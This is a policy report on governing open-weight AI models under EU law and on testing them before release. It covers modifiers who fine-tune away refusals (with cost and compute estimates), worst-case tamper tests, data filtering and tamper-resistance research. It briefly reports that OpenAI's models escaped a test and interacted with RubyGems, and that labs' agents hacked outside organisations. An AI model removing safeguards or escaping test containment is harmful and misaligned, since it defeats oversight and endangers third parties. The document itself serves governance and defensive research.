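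In September 2026, the month Xi visited President Trump in Washington, the United States and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, AsiaOne reports. Neither limits open releases. The channel could still help if an attacker used a Chinese open-weight model against an American target, because both governments would want to establish quickly that the attacker wasn't acting for Beijing.

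The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), whose members include both countries, met on 23 July to discuss digital policy and AI. Meyers and his co-authors take that meeting as their starting point for asking what a ban on open-weight models would mean for digital sovereignty. APEC works by consensus and its declarations don't bind members, so it could encourage common testing standards but couldn't enforce a ban.

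National testing institutes also cooperate through an international network founded in November 2024, whose members include the UK, the United States, the EU, Japan and South Korea. The network develops shared testing methods but can't approve or block a release. Its first joint test used Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1. China isn't a member, so the network has no formal access to Chinese models before publication. Its members can only test the weights afterwards, as CAISI and AISI did with Kimi K3.

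## What can a regulator do once weights have been copied and modified?

After a developer publishes a model's weights, EU regulators can still fine the developer and give it orders. They have much less power over the people who copy, change and host the files. A hypothetical case shows who has duties at each stage.

A company in Singapore, with no office or assets in the EU or the US, trains a highly capable model with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and publishes the weights under the MIT licence. A hosting site mirrors the files. An unknown user trains the model to stop refusing harmful requests and uploads the new version. A cloud company sells access to that version, and a Spanish company builds a customer-service chatbot on it.

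| Stage | Duties under EU law | What the law doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| The developer publishes the weights | All the duties for a model with systemic risk | Copies that other people hold |
| A site mirrors the files | Handle reports of illegal content | Checking what a model can do |
| A user removes the refusals | None under the AI Act | Publishing an altered model, unless that is a crime in itself |
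| A cloud company sells access | Tell people they are dealing with AI, if it offers a chatbot | Screening requests, testing the model, reporting serious incidents |
| A company sells a product | The same, plus stricter duties for high-risk uses and liability for some defects | Evaluating the model's systemic risks |

### The developer and the hosting site

The Singapore company is the model's provider under the AI Act, even though it charges nothing and has no European office. The open-source exemption doesn't apply because the training compute is above 10²⁵ FLOP. The company must notify the Commission, appoint an EU representative before release, and evaluate the model and reduce its systemic risks. If it does none of this, the AI Office has nobody in the EU to contact.

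If the company's terms clearly excluded the EU market, the European Commission would treat the Spanish company as the provider instead. The Spanish company would have to evaluate a model it hadn't trained, perhaps without knowing what data went into it. The rule makes somebody in Europe responsible, but it lets a developer pass its hardest duties to a much smaller company.

The hosting site is not a provider, and hosting a mirror doesn't count as placing the model on the market, because only the first supply in the EU does. The site's duties come from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries. It must let people report illegal content, and it can become liable if it knows about such content and leaves it up. But governments may not require it to monitor everything it stores, and a capable model's weights are not illegal in themselves.

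### When a modifier becomes a provider

The AI Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties, so the Commission addressed this in its guidelines. Under these guidelines, a downstream modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

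For the Singapore model, a third of 4 × 10²⁵ is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose the model has 100 billion active parameters and the company trained it on about 67 trillion tokens. The unknown user fine-tunes it with three passes over 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, or 30 million tokens in total. By the usual formula, this takes 6 × 100 billion × 30 million, or 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

| Amount of compute | FLOP | Compared with the user's change |
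|---|---|---|
| Original training | 4 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 million times as much |
| One third of the original | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 740,000 times as much |
| Line if the original's compute is unknown | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 185,000 times as much |
| Removing the refusals | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | – |

An Nvidia H100 running at 40% of its top speed would take about 13 hours to make the user's change. Reaching the threshold would take more than a thousand H100s running at that speed for a year. Real modifications can take even less computing than the user's change. In *Badllama 3* (2024), Dmitrii Volkov removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3 70B in half an hour on a single chip.

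Removing a model's refusals takes far less compute than the rule's threshold because compute depends on the amount of training text. The number of parameters stays the same, so a user would have to train on about 22 trillion tokens, a third as many as the original developer used, to reach the threshold. Refusing is a narrow behavior that a few thousand examples can undo. The rule would also miss changes that add a dangerous skill. Training the same model on 100 billion tokens about hacking would take 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than half of 1% of the threshold.

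If a modifier doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is fixed at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models. A developer that keeps its compute secret can therefore lower the threshold for people who modify its model, in this case to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

A modifier who did cross the threshold would have to document the change, have a copyright policy and a training summary for the new data, and appoint an EU representative if based outside the EU. Because the Singapore model has systemic risk, the modifier would also have to notify the Commission and meet the duties in Article 55.

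### Why the Commission set the line so high

The Commission expects a change of that size to alter a model enough to justify new paperwork, and to involve enough data to raise copyright questions. It set the threshold as a share of the original model's compute, not a fixed amount, so that large and small models would be treated alike. Fine-tuning on the same data takes more compute for a large model, so people modifying large models would reach a fixed threshold with less data.

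The main practical reason for limiting which modifiers count as providers is to protect people who build on other people's models. The European Commission's FAQ says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, so that most can work without an excessive burden. The guidelines say that few modifications may meet the test for this today and call the test "primarily forward-looking".

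This rule makes sense for paperwork, since Qwen alone has well over 100,000 derivatives and the AI Office would learn little from a copyright policy for each of them. But it works poorly for safety, because the danger of a change has little to do with how much compute it takes.

The Commission holds anyone who makes large changes to a model responsible for systemic risk, because the original developer can't reasonably foresee what those changes will do. By implication, the developer should foresee small changes, and removing refusals is the most predictable one. So the Singapore company should have assessed its model as if the refusals were already gone. This puts the duty on the party best able to carry it out, but it works only before publication and only if the company cooperates.

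The one-third compute figure is only indicative, so the Commission could argue that removing refusals from a very capable model significantly changes its systemic risk and makes whoever does this a provider. That reading fits the underlying test better than the compute figure does. It would help against a company that sells "uncensored" versions under its own name, but not against an anonymous account.

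### The cloud company and the product

The cloud company neither developed nor substantially changed the model, so it isn't the model's provider either. If it offers a chatbot, it must tell users that they are dealing with AI. It doesn't have to add filters to make up for the model's missing refusals or tell the AI Office if a customer uses the model in an attack.

The Spanish company is the provider of an AI system, a separate role with its own duties. A customer-service chatbot mostly needs the same notice to users. If the company used the model to screen job applicants, it would face the stricter rules for high-risk systems, which start to apply in December 2027. Under the European Commission's *Article 83*, a national authority that finds formal faults in a high-risk system, such as missing technical documentation, can require the company to correct them. If the company doesn't, the authority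 can restrict the product or order a recall. Some countries may struggle to enforce these rules. By March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be the single point of contact for such supervision, according to Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026).

The Spanish company also has a right to documentation from the Singapore developer. Even if it gets the documents, they will describe a model that refuses harmful requests, and the model in its chatbot does not.

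### What the AI Office can order

The AI Office's strongest powers apply to providers. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may ask a provider to comply with its documentation, copyright and representation duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask for risk reduction only after its own evaluation of the model has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request.

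| Measure | Effect on the developer's own service and download page | Effect on copies elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigation | The developer adds filters or publishes corrected weights | None, unless holders switch to the new version |
| Restriction | The developer blocks users in the EU | None |
| Withdrawal | The developer stops supplying the model | Fewer new copies, if mirrors also remove it |
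| Recall | The developer tells users to stop using the model | Depends on each user's cooperation |

A recall would still have some value, though it would work best on the users who pose the least risk. Hospitals, banks and public bodies would probably stop using a model that the Commission had publicly recalled, because continuing would be hard to defend if something went wrong.

The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with a developer before it requests a measure under Article 93. The developer can offer commitments during this dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding. This may be the most useful part of the article for open weights. A developer could commit to keeping a model on its own servers until it had fixed a problem, and the Commission could enforce that commitment while the developer still held the only copy.

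But it is unclear whether the AI Office can act before a model is released. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, describes the Act as product legislation, built around a product's entry into the market. He told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that using the powers on unreleased models raises "complex interpretive questions". The Commission replies that the developer's duty to manage systemic risk runs from the start of the main training run, but this doesn't settle when the Commission may forbid a release. For open weights, the power is legally clearest after publication, when it is least effective.

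### What a fine can achieve

The Commission can fine a provider only if it acted intentionally or negligently, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The grounds include breaking the Act's rules, refusing access for an evaluation, giving misleading information and failing to carry out a measure under Article 93.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies to any company with turnover below €500 million. A start-up that publishes a powerful model could face a fine far above 3% of its turnover, while a company with €40 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €1.2 billion. A fine can make the developer and other developers more careful about their next release, but it can't retrieve copies of the weights.

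The Singapore company has little to fear from a Commission fine. EU member states will enforce the fine against property on their territory, but the company has none there, and courts elsewhere rarely collect another government's penalties. The Commission would have to rely on the company wanting to do business in Europe later. Alibaba, which sells cloud services in the EU, has a strong interest in doing so, but a small laboratory or an anonymous group may have none.

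Appointing a representative would help the AI Office get documents and answers, but it wouldn't solve this problem, because Article 101 provides for fines on providers, not on their representatives.

### How the Commission has used these powers

Since August 2026 the Commission has publicly used only its power to ask for information. Cornelißen reports that the requests of 24 August went to more than 30 developers, mostly companies that weren't yet in informal contact with the AI Office. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed that this was the first use of the new powers but didn't name the companies (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The public therefore doesn't know whether Moonshot or Z.ai received a request.

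According to Soares, some of the questions concerned how developers monitor their models after release. A developer that has published its weights can answer only for its own service. The answers could still be useful if they show the AI Office how little such developers know about how their models are used.

The more serious cases concern closed models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes an EU investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations. The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software package repository. No fine for this has become public.

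The November open letter that Uuk summarises also urged the Commission to move from information requests to evaluations, removal from the market and fines. This suggests that the Commission hadn't yet used Article 93 or Article 101 against anyone. How either would work against an open-weight developer is therefore untested.

Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators might require a model's internet access to be restricted until its developer had fixed a safety problem. OpenAI could restrict one of its own agents this way. The Singapore company couldn't restrict a model running on somebody else's server, but the cloud company in the example could.

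### Hosting sites as a point of control

Hosting sites sometimes remove models, which can make them harder to find. The best-known cases concern abusive content more than dangerous abilities. In 2022 Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from a message board known for hateful content. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, banned models made to depict real people after pressure from payment companies. That July, the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face.

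Hosting sites usually leave up models whose refusals have been removed. For *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), Bahrad Sokhansanj analysed 8,608 repositories of models altered to weaken their safeguards. He tested 20 of the altered models, which complied with 80% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19% for unaltered ones. The uploads were public and their makers often advertised the changes, so the sites could have found them easily.

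Hosting sites have good reasons to leave up many models that have been altered to remove refusals. Security staff need a model that will analyse an attack, as Hugging Face's own team did in July 2026, and novelists and extremism researchers also run into refusals. Most altered models are too weak to add much risk. Removing them all would inconvenience these users, and a determined attacker could still strip the refusals from the original weights in an afternoon.

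Deleting a popular model also breaks lawful users' software. When the company Runway deleted the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, programs that fetched the files from that address stopped working until somebody changed them. The model remained available because other users put copies back on the same site. Nobody seems to have measured how much disruption a wider removal policy would cause.

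Even a hosting site willing to cooperate would struggle to find every copy. It can recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, but compressing the weights changes the hash. Comparing the weights themselves can reveal lightly altered versions, though this takes more work. People can also share files directly, without using a site.

Removal is most useful in the first hours after a release, before many people have finished downloading terabytes of data. The AI Office can ask a site for help at that point, but Article 93 doesn't let it order the site to act. If the Commission had formally withdrawn the model, it could argue that the mirrored files were illegal content under the Digital Services Act. No court has ruled on that argument.

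A better solution would be to let the Commission directly order large hosting sites, and companies that sell access to models, to withdraw a model. It should use this power only against named models in which tests have found a serious danger, and it should publish its reasons and allow a quick appeal. An order wouldn't stop a state-backed group, but it would make the model less convenient for the much larger number of attackers who use whatever is cheap and easy.

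### Cloud companies and app stores

Cloud companies are probably the best remaining point of control for the largest models, because few attackers own enough hardware to run them. A company that runs the model itself and sells the answers can filter and monitor every request. But if it only rents out machines, it would have to inspect its customers' private data to learn which model they run. That would destroy the privacy that leads hospitals and banks to use open weights.

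EU law could reasonably require companies that sell access to a model with systemic risk to monitor for serious misuse and report incidents, because they already have the logs that the original developer lacks. The duty would raise prices somewhat and might push some customers to hosts outside Europe. It would also do nothing about smaller models like DeepSeek's Flash family, which attackers can run on a few rented chips.

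App stores can block a foreign company's app, but not the spread of its model's weights. In January 2025, the companies behind DeepSeek's app told Italy's data protection authority that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. The authority ordered them to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. That June, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act because it transferred data to China.

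These cases show that an authority can pressure a developer with no EU office through the American companies that distribute its products. But throughout the dispute, anyone in Italy could download DeepSeek's weights or use them through another host. This was a reasonable outcome for a privacy complaint, since a person who runs the weights at home sends no data to China, but it would be a failure if the danger were in the model itself.

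### Who pays, and who can go to prison

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, including software, and victims don't have to prove carelessness. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a business, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

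In the example, someone injured by the chatbot, perhaps after following dangerous instructions for using an appliance, could claim against the Spanish company. The unknown user would probably be exempt as a hobbyist, even if the victim could find them. The Singapore company might be liable if its free release supports a paid service, although it could argue that the model's refusals worked when it was released.

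Gori raises a related defence, that a product left the manufacturer's control against the manufacturer's will. This may help a company whose model escapes from a test, but it can't help one that published the weights on purpose.

The Commission's guidelines don't apply to liability law, so the one-third rule doesn't settle who counts as a manufacturer. Under the directive, a business that substantially modifies a product and sells it can become liable as its manufacturer. A court could decide that removing a model's refusals was a substantial modification, however little compute it took. A company that sells altered models could therefore have no duties as a provider under the AI Act and still have to compensate a victim.

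The directive is much less useful to victims of an attack. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to private property or loss of personal data, so a company that loses a week's business to hackers gets nothing. It would have to sue under national negligence law and show that the cloud company or developer should have prevented the attack. In 2025 the Commission dropped a proposed directive that would have made such claims easier to prove. The American proposals leave victims with similar problems.

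Criminal law applies to what people do with a model, whether or not its weights are open. Breaking into a computer is a crime across the EU, and a 2013 directive also covers people who distribute programs made mainly for that purpose, intending others to use them for crime. The directive could cover someone who tunes a model for break-ins and sells it to criminals, but almost certainly not someone who merely removes a general-purpose model's refusals. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also banned AI systems that generate child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, as Yicai reports.

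Punishing people who misuse a model burdens everyone else the least, because it doesn't restrict lawful uses. It works when the police can identify the offender, as they often can when fraud or offences involving sexual images take place within one country. It works badly against groups like Vapor Panda, whose members are unlikely to appear in a European court.

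## How can an open-weight model be tested before release?

Testing before release matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because fines and recalls can't remove the copies that other people hold. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also change it, so its developer has to estimate what the model could do after someone else has modified it. Most developers instead test the model as they will ship it, with its refusals in place. This suits a closed model, because customers use it in roughly that form.

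OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, the pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025, show how much further training can change a model's score. One test requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score about 20% on it. The model as shipped scored zero because it refused to answer. A version that OpenAI had trained to stop refusing and to be better at biology scored higher than the experts. A regulator who saw only the score of zero might have concluded that the model had no dangerous knowledge.

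Refusals also make models hard to compare. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks SaferAI gave it, while Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. These results reflect the two companies' safeguards, but they don't show which model would be more dangerous without them.

### What a worst-case test measures

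In a worst-case test, the evaluator decides how much data, skill and computing power a capable adversary would have, uses those resources to make the model as dangerous as possible, and measures what the model can then do.

The result of a test depends heavily on the resources the attacker is assumed to have. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) scored models from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly they answered harmful requests. Against a deliberately weak attack, one defence cut a small Qwen model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, the defended model scored at least 0.82. A developer that reported only the weak attack's result could truthfully describe the defence as a success.

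Tests of an open-weight model should account for skilled adversaries, even though most people who download a model are unskilled, because a professional team can remove its safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) at Z.ai and the AI safety and governance organisation Concordia AI, makes this argument. It divides adversaries into ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to the original developer's.

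The altered model also has to remain useful. Hossain and colleagues counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that limit, the attack that made one Qwen model look most harmful also cut its score on the general test from 59% to 18%. The model would comply with almost any request but was probably too damaged to help much.

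Even a good worst-case test gives only a lower bound, since a better team or a larger budget might bring out more.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known worst-case test, which OpenAI ran on its own larger gpt-oss model. The researchers assumed an adversary who couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but had strong engineers, specialised data and millions of dollars' worth of computing. They applied OpenAI's most effective training methods to the model. One version complied with nearly every request. They trained another to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and a third in hacking, using 264 challenges from security competitions.

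The team mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both fields. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For biology, the team also compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open-weight models |
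|---|---|---|
| Practical biology knowledge that is hard to look up | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers on creating biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory protocols | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
| Four biology tests with the non-profit SecureBio | About equal on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |
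| Professional-level hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both scored zero | Not compared |

The extra training helped much more in biology than in hacking. Much of the biology gain came from ending refusals and from web browsing, but gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, and browsing rarely helped with them. It mostly failed those tasks because it managed its time poorly, had trouble with its tools and gave up too early. Wallace and colleagues estimate that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of the software, but would probably be noticed on a live system.

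These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. The altered model was generally less capable than o3, and on most biology tests some existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase biological risk but would not significantly advance what the best models could do.

That conclusion was reasonable in August 2025. The team didn't give the other open-weight models the same extra training, but this omission would have exaggerated the risk that gpt-oss added. The tests could still have missed some risk because the training data was fairly small, the tools were simple, and nobody tried to restore the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out before training. OpenAI also chose the adversary, the threshold and most of the tests, and made the decision itself.

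The results also went out of date quickly. No model in the study could attack a simulated network without hints, but less than a year later GLM-5.2 got about a third of the way through AISI's 32-step attack. Extra training on hacking might help a newer model more than it helped gpt-oss, because newer models are better at managing long tasks.

### Do other developers publish worst-case tests?

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded language models that different organisations had released by October 2025. The documentation for six models mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, often in only a few sentences. Only the documentation for gpt-oss reported a test of what the model could do after deliberate tampering. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering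 or releasing it in stages. Developers may have done some of this work without reporting it.

Z.ai has since gone further than most. In August 2026 it said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as*, 2026). Selected security partners got access first. Z.ai also published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks, CyberGym and ExploitBench (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). Concordia's Gabriel Wagner said he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying weights before (eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*).

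This was an improvement on GLM-5.2, for which Z.ai published no safety framework. But benchmark scores don't show what capabilities an adversary could add by retraining the model. Axios reports that Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, so more training of that kind may further improve its hacking ability. In November, Tse and colleagues called worst-case testing after hostile retraining "a necessary step for open-weight release". They describe GLM-5.3's staged release but give no results from such a test.

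American practice is uneven too. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* commits the company to robust safety testing and staged releases. The company released its first open-weight model, Inkling, in July 2026. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found its model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American laboratories. OpenAI's study still appears to be the only detailed worst-case test that a major developer has published. Fear of helping attackers is a weak reason to withhold such a test, since OpenAI published its study while describing the training only in outline and keeping the altered weights private.

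### Filtering the training data

A developer that finds a dangerous ability can try to keep the next model from learning it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They used a list of key terms to flag documents that might contain knowledge related to biological weapons. One version of the filter removed every flagged document, which was 8 to 9% of the total. In another, a small classifier checked some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

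The standard benchmark can overstate how much a model has learned. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing should give 25%, but always choosing the longest answer gives 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder version in which the model never saw the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no measurable loss of general knowledge.

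The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Retraining on harmless encyclopedia articles didn't restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid the safeguards in the other models.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that an attacker who already had suitable text could undo the filtering for less than $100 of computing. Getting the text may be the greater obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that the biology text they used came from a project that cost over $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

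Filtering also fails if someone supplies the missing information while the model is running. The filtered models answered well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a paper's abstract along with each question. Adding a second defence, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, largely prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both retraining and supplied text. This weakness matters less when the information is easy to find, because an attacker could read it themselves, than when the model can combine scattered sources that a novice couldn't.

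Later studies support part of the result. Maiwald and colleagues cite two from 2026, by Rathi and Radford and by Roland and colleagues, which found that filtering reduces the unwanted ability more in larger language models. Maiwald and colleagues left viral proteins out of the training data for models that learn from protein sequences instead of text, and found the same pattern in models of up to 3 billion parameters. However, retraining the largest model on the missing proteins restored its performance for $47 to $79. The sequences were readily available, so an attacker would not face the shortage of data that might protect a language model.

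Undoing the filter cost roughly three to six times as much for the 3-billion-parameter model as for the 650-million one. If the cost kept rising in proportion to size, restoring a model a hundred times larger than the largest one tested would cost about $8,000. Nobody has tested this extrapolation, but $8,000 would be a tiny part of the budget OpenAI assumed.

The evidence from gpt-oss is less encouraging. OpenAI filtered the model's training data for hazardous biology and roughly halved its use of several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability for which OpenAI hadn't halved those datasets. This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, because halving the relevant text is a much weaker measure than removing nearly all of it. But it means a developer's statement that it "filtered the data" is nearly worthless without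 test results.

Data filtering is least proven for hacking, where the evidence of real misuse is strongest. Casper and colleagues leave open whether it can separate attack skills from the closely related skills that defenders need. Kimi K3.1 Pro had strong hacking results even though Moonshot reportedly removed hacking data, which suggests that separating the two is difficult.

### Training a model to resist tampering

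The other main defence changes the training process so that a safeguard is hard to remove later. Some methods, called unlearning, try to remove dangerous knowledge from the model. Others simulate attacks during training so that the model still refuses harmful requests after a real attack. Researchers measure success by how much retraining is needed to bring back the harmful behaviour.

Defences usually look much better in their inventors' tests than in anyone else's. Casper and colleagues report that inventors often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but the best defences have withstood only several hundred training steps when outsiders attacked them. These figures aren't directly comparable, since one step can use many examples. A standard unit would help, and money would be the most useful one for a regulator.

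Hossain and colleagues compared models more fairly by running the same nine kinds of tampering on 21 of them, including five with published defences. Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 while staying useful. The most successful defence lowered the highest harmfulness score by 0.12, but the defended model got only about 18% on the general test, compared with 45% for the original. All 21 models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but in early tests, two larger models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were no more resistant.

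*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) describes a newer approach that works during the main training run. It combines filtering the training text with repeatedly training the model away from the unwanted subject, which was medical knowledge in the experiment. In a model with 1 billion parameters, undoing this took more than 20 times as much medical text as undoing filtering alone. If the same ratio held for the models in *Deep Ignorance*, the computing would still cost an attacker less than $2,000, but the attack would need about 6 billion tokens of suitable text, which could be a serious obstacle in a narrow field. Independent researchers need to test the result on a larger model.

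No published defence is strong enough to justify releasing a model that would be dangerous without it. Filtering can still be worthwhile, because it makes misuse harder and stops some careless users from removing a safeguard by accident. But the decision to release should depend mainly on what the altered model can do.

### Measurements that don't exist yet

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems, several of which concern measurement. The table gives those that matter most for a release decision.

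| Missing measurement | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| A standard set of tests covering all the main ways to alter a model | Developers can choose the attacks that their model survives |
| Which attacks a tester can safely leave out | Trying every attack and setting costs too much |
| How far the need for specialised data slows attackers | The computing may cost only tens of dollars, so data could be the main barrier |
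| Whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless text | A filter might remove every dangerous document and still fail |
| How well a model that lacks expert knowledge can use a search tool | A filtered model may recover much of its lost ability by looking things up |
| A cheap way to test thousands of altered versions | Nobody knows how dangerous most published derivatives are |

*TamperBench* partly fills the first gap, but its published results cover refusals, not missing knowledge. The data question may be the most valuable to answer, since the case for filtering largely depends on it. Researchers could give several teams the same filtered model and different amounts of money, then record how much of the missing knowledge each team recovers. They could use a harmless subject, as Glarou and Jaggi did, to avoid producing a dangerous model.

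### What a pre-release file should contain

A credible file would let an outsider judge the release decision without having to trust the developer. It should contain:

- the exact version of the weights that the developer tested, and any later changes (OpenAI tested a near-final version of gpt-oss);
- the assumed adversary's data, skill and computing budget, with reasons;
- results for the model as shipped, without refusals, and after further training in each dangerous field, with search tools and generous running time;
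- the same tests on the best existing open-weight models, ideally after the same further training, and on a model from a fixed earlier date;
- the cheapest known way to defeat each safeguard, measured in money and text, and how much general ability the model lost;
- what the developer filtered from the training data, how much, and how it checked the filter;
- what nobody tested, and how uncertain the results are;
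- the level of risk that would have stopped the release, which the developer should set before seeing the results.

Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones and would suspend a release in the red zone. But they recommend a "holistic judgment" that weighs the model's abilities, its likely users and society's defences. This is sensible, though it lets a developer facing a release deadline decide after testing that a worrying score is acceptable.

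Outsiders should carry out at least some of the attacks, because people who invent defences often overrate them. These outsiders need the full weights and enough time to prepare data. GLM-5.3's two weeks may be too short for this. The developer can publish a version of the file without the details that would help an attacker.

A file also needs updating. Tse and colleagues propose repeating the affected tests after any material change to the model's training data, later training, design or tools, or to how the developer releases it. Moonshot's move from a hosted service to published weights would count as such a change, even though the model itself was the same.

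Small models don't need all of these tests. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models are about 400 times larger than others, so one standard for all of them makes little sense. Tse and colleagues would require the most testing for models that exceed the best closed models and the least for those well below them. A fixed limit is also needed, because the best closed models keep improving.

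Cost is a poor reason for the largest developers to skip worst-case testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro's pre-training would have cost about $27 million, assuming $4 per hour for each H100 chip, the price Maiwald and colleagues use, and chips running at 40% of their top speed. A worst-case test with $1 million of computing would have added less than 4%.

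## What do regulators need to test open models themselves?

A regulator can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission, because it can download the same files as everyone else. It could also run the worst-case tests that most developers don't publish, if it had the machines and specialists. So far, public bodies have mostly tested these models as released, usually after the weights were public.

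CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is an example of such a test. According to CAISI, Z.ai released the weights on 16 June. CAISI completed the assessment 22 days later, on 8 July, and published it on 17 July.

### From download to a working model

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on cloud servers it controlled. It sent no requests to Z.ai's service or any other host, so Z.ai never saw the questions. CAISI therefore tested the model much as someone with a private copy would use it.

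CAISI ran a version of the model that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, which halves the memory needed. It chose this version because Z.ai appears to serve the same one to its customers. CAISI also followed Z.ai's recommended settings, including one that keeps the model's earlier reasoning available to it at later steps.

CAISI then checked its setup by reproducing the scores Z.ai had published for two tests, one of graduate-level science questions and one of competition mathematics. Much lower scores from its copy would have meant that the compression or the settings were at fault.

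An evaluator with a faulty setup can badly underestimate a model's abilities. This happened to Japan's AI Safety Institute when it first tested GLM-5.3, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The institute used ExploitBench, a test built on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. A model earns up to 16 points per flaw, depending on how powerful an attack it builds. GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points, well below the older GLM-5.2's 2.80.

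The institute's staff read the logs and found that on 32 of the 41 tasks GLM-5.3 had never called the tool that scores its attacks. They changed three settings that control how the test software handles the model's reasoning, and GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34. GLM-5.2 reached 3.37 with the same changes, and the closed model Claude Opus 4.8 scored 5.22. The institute doesn't know how much each setting contributed, because it changed all three at once.

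CAISI's check might not have caught a fault like this, because it used short questions that a model can answer without tools. CAISI had no hacking score to reproduce, since Z.ai hadn't published one for GLM-5.2. Z.ai did publish an ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3, equal to about 8.70 points, so the Japanese institute could compare its result with that. Developers who publish their results on long tasks make it easier for a regulator to notice its own mistakes.

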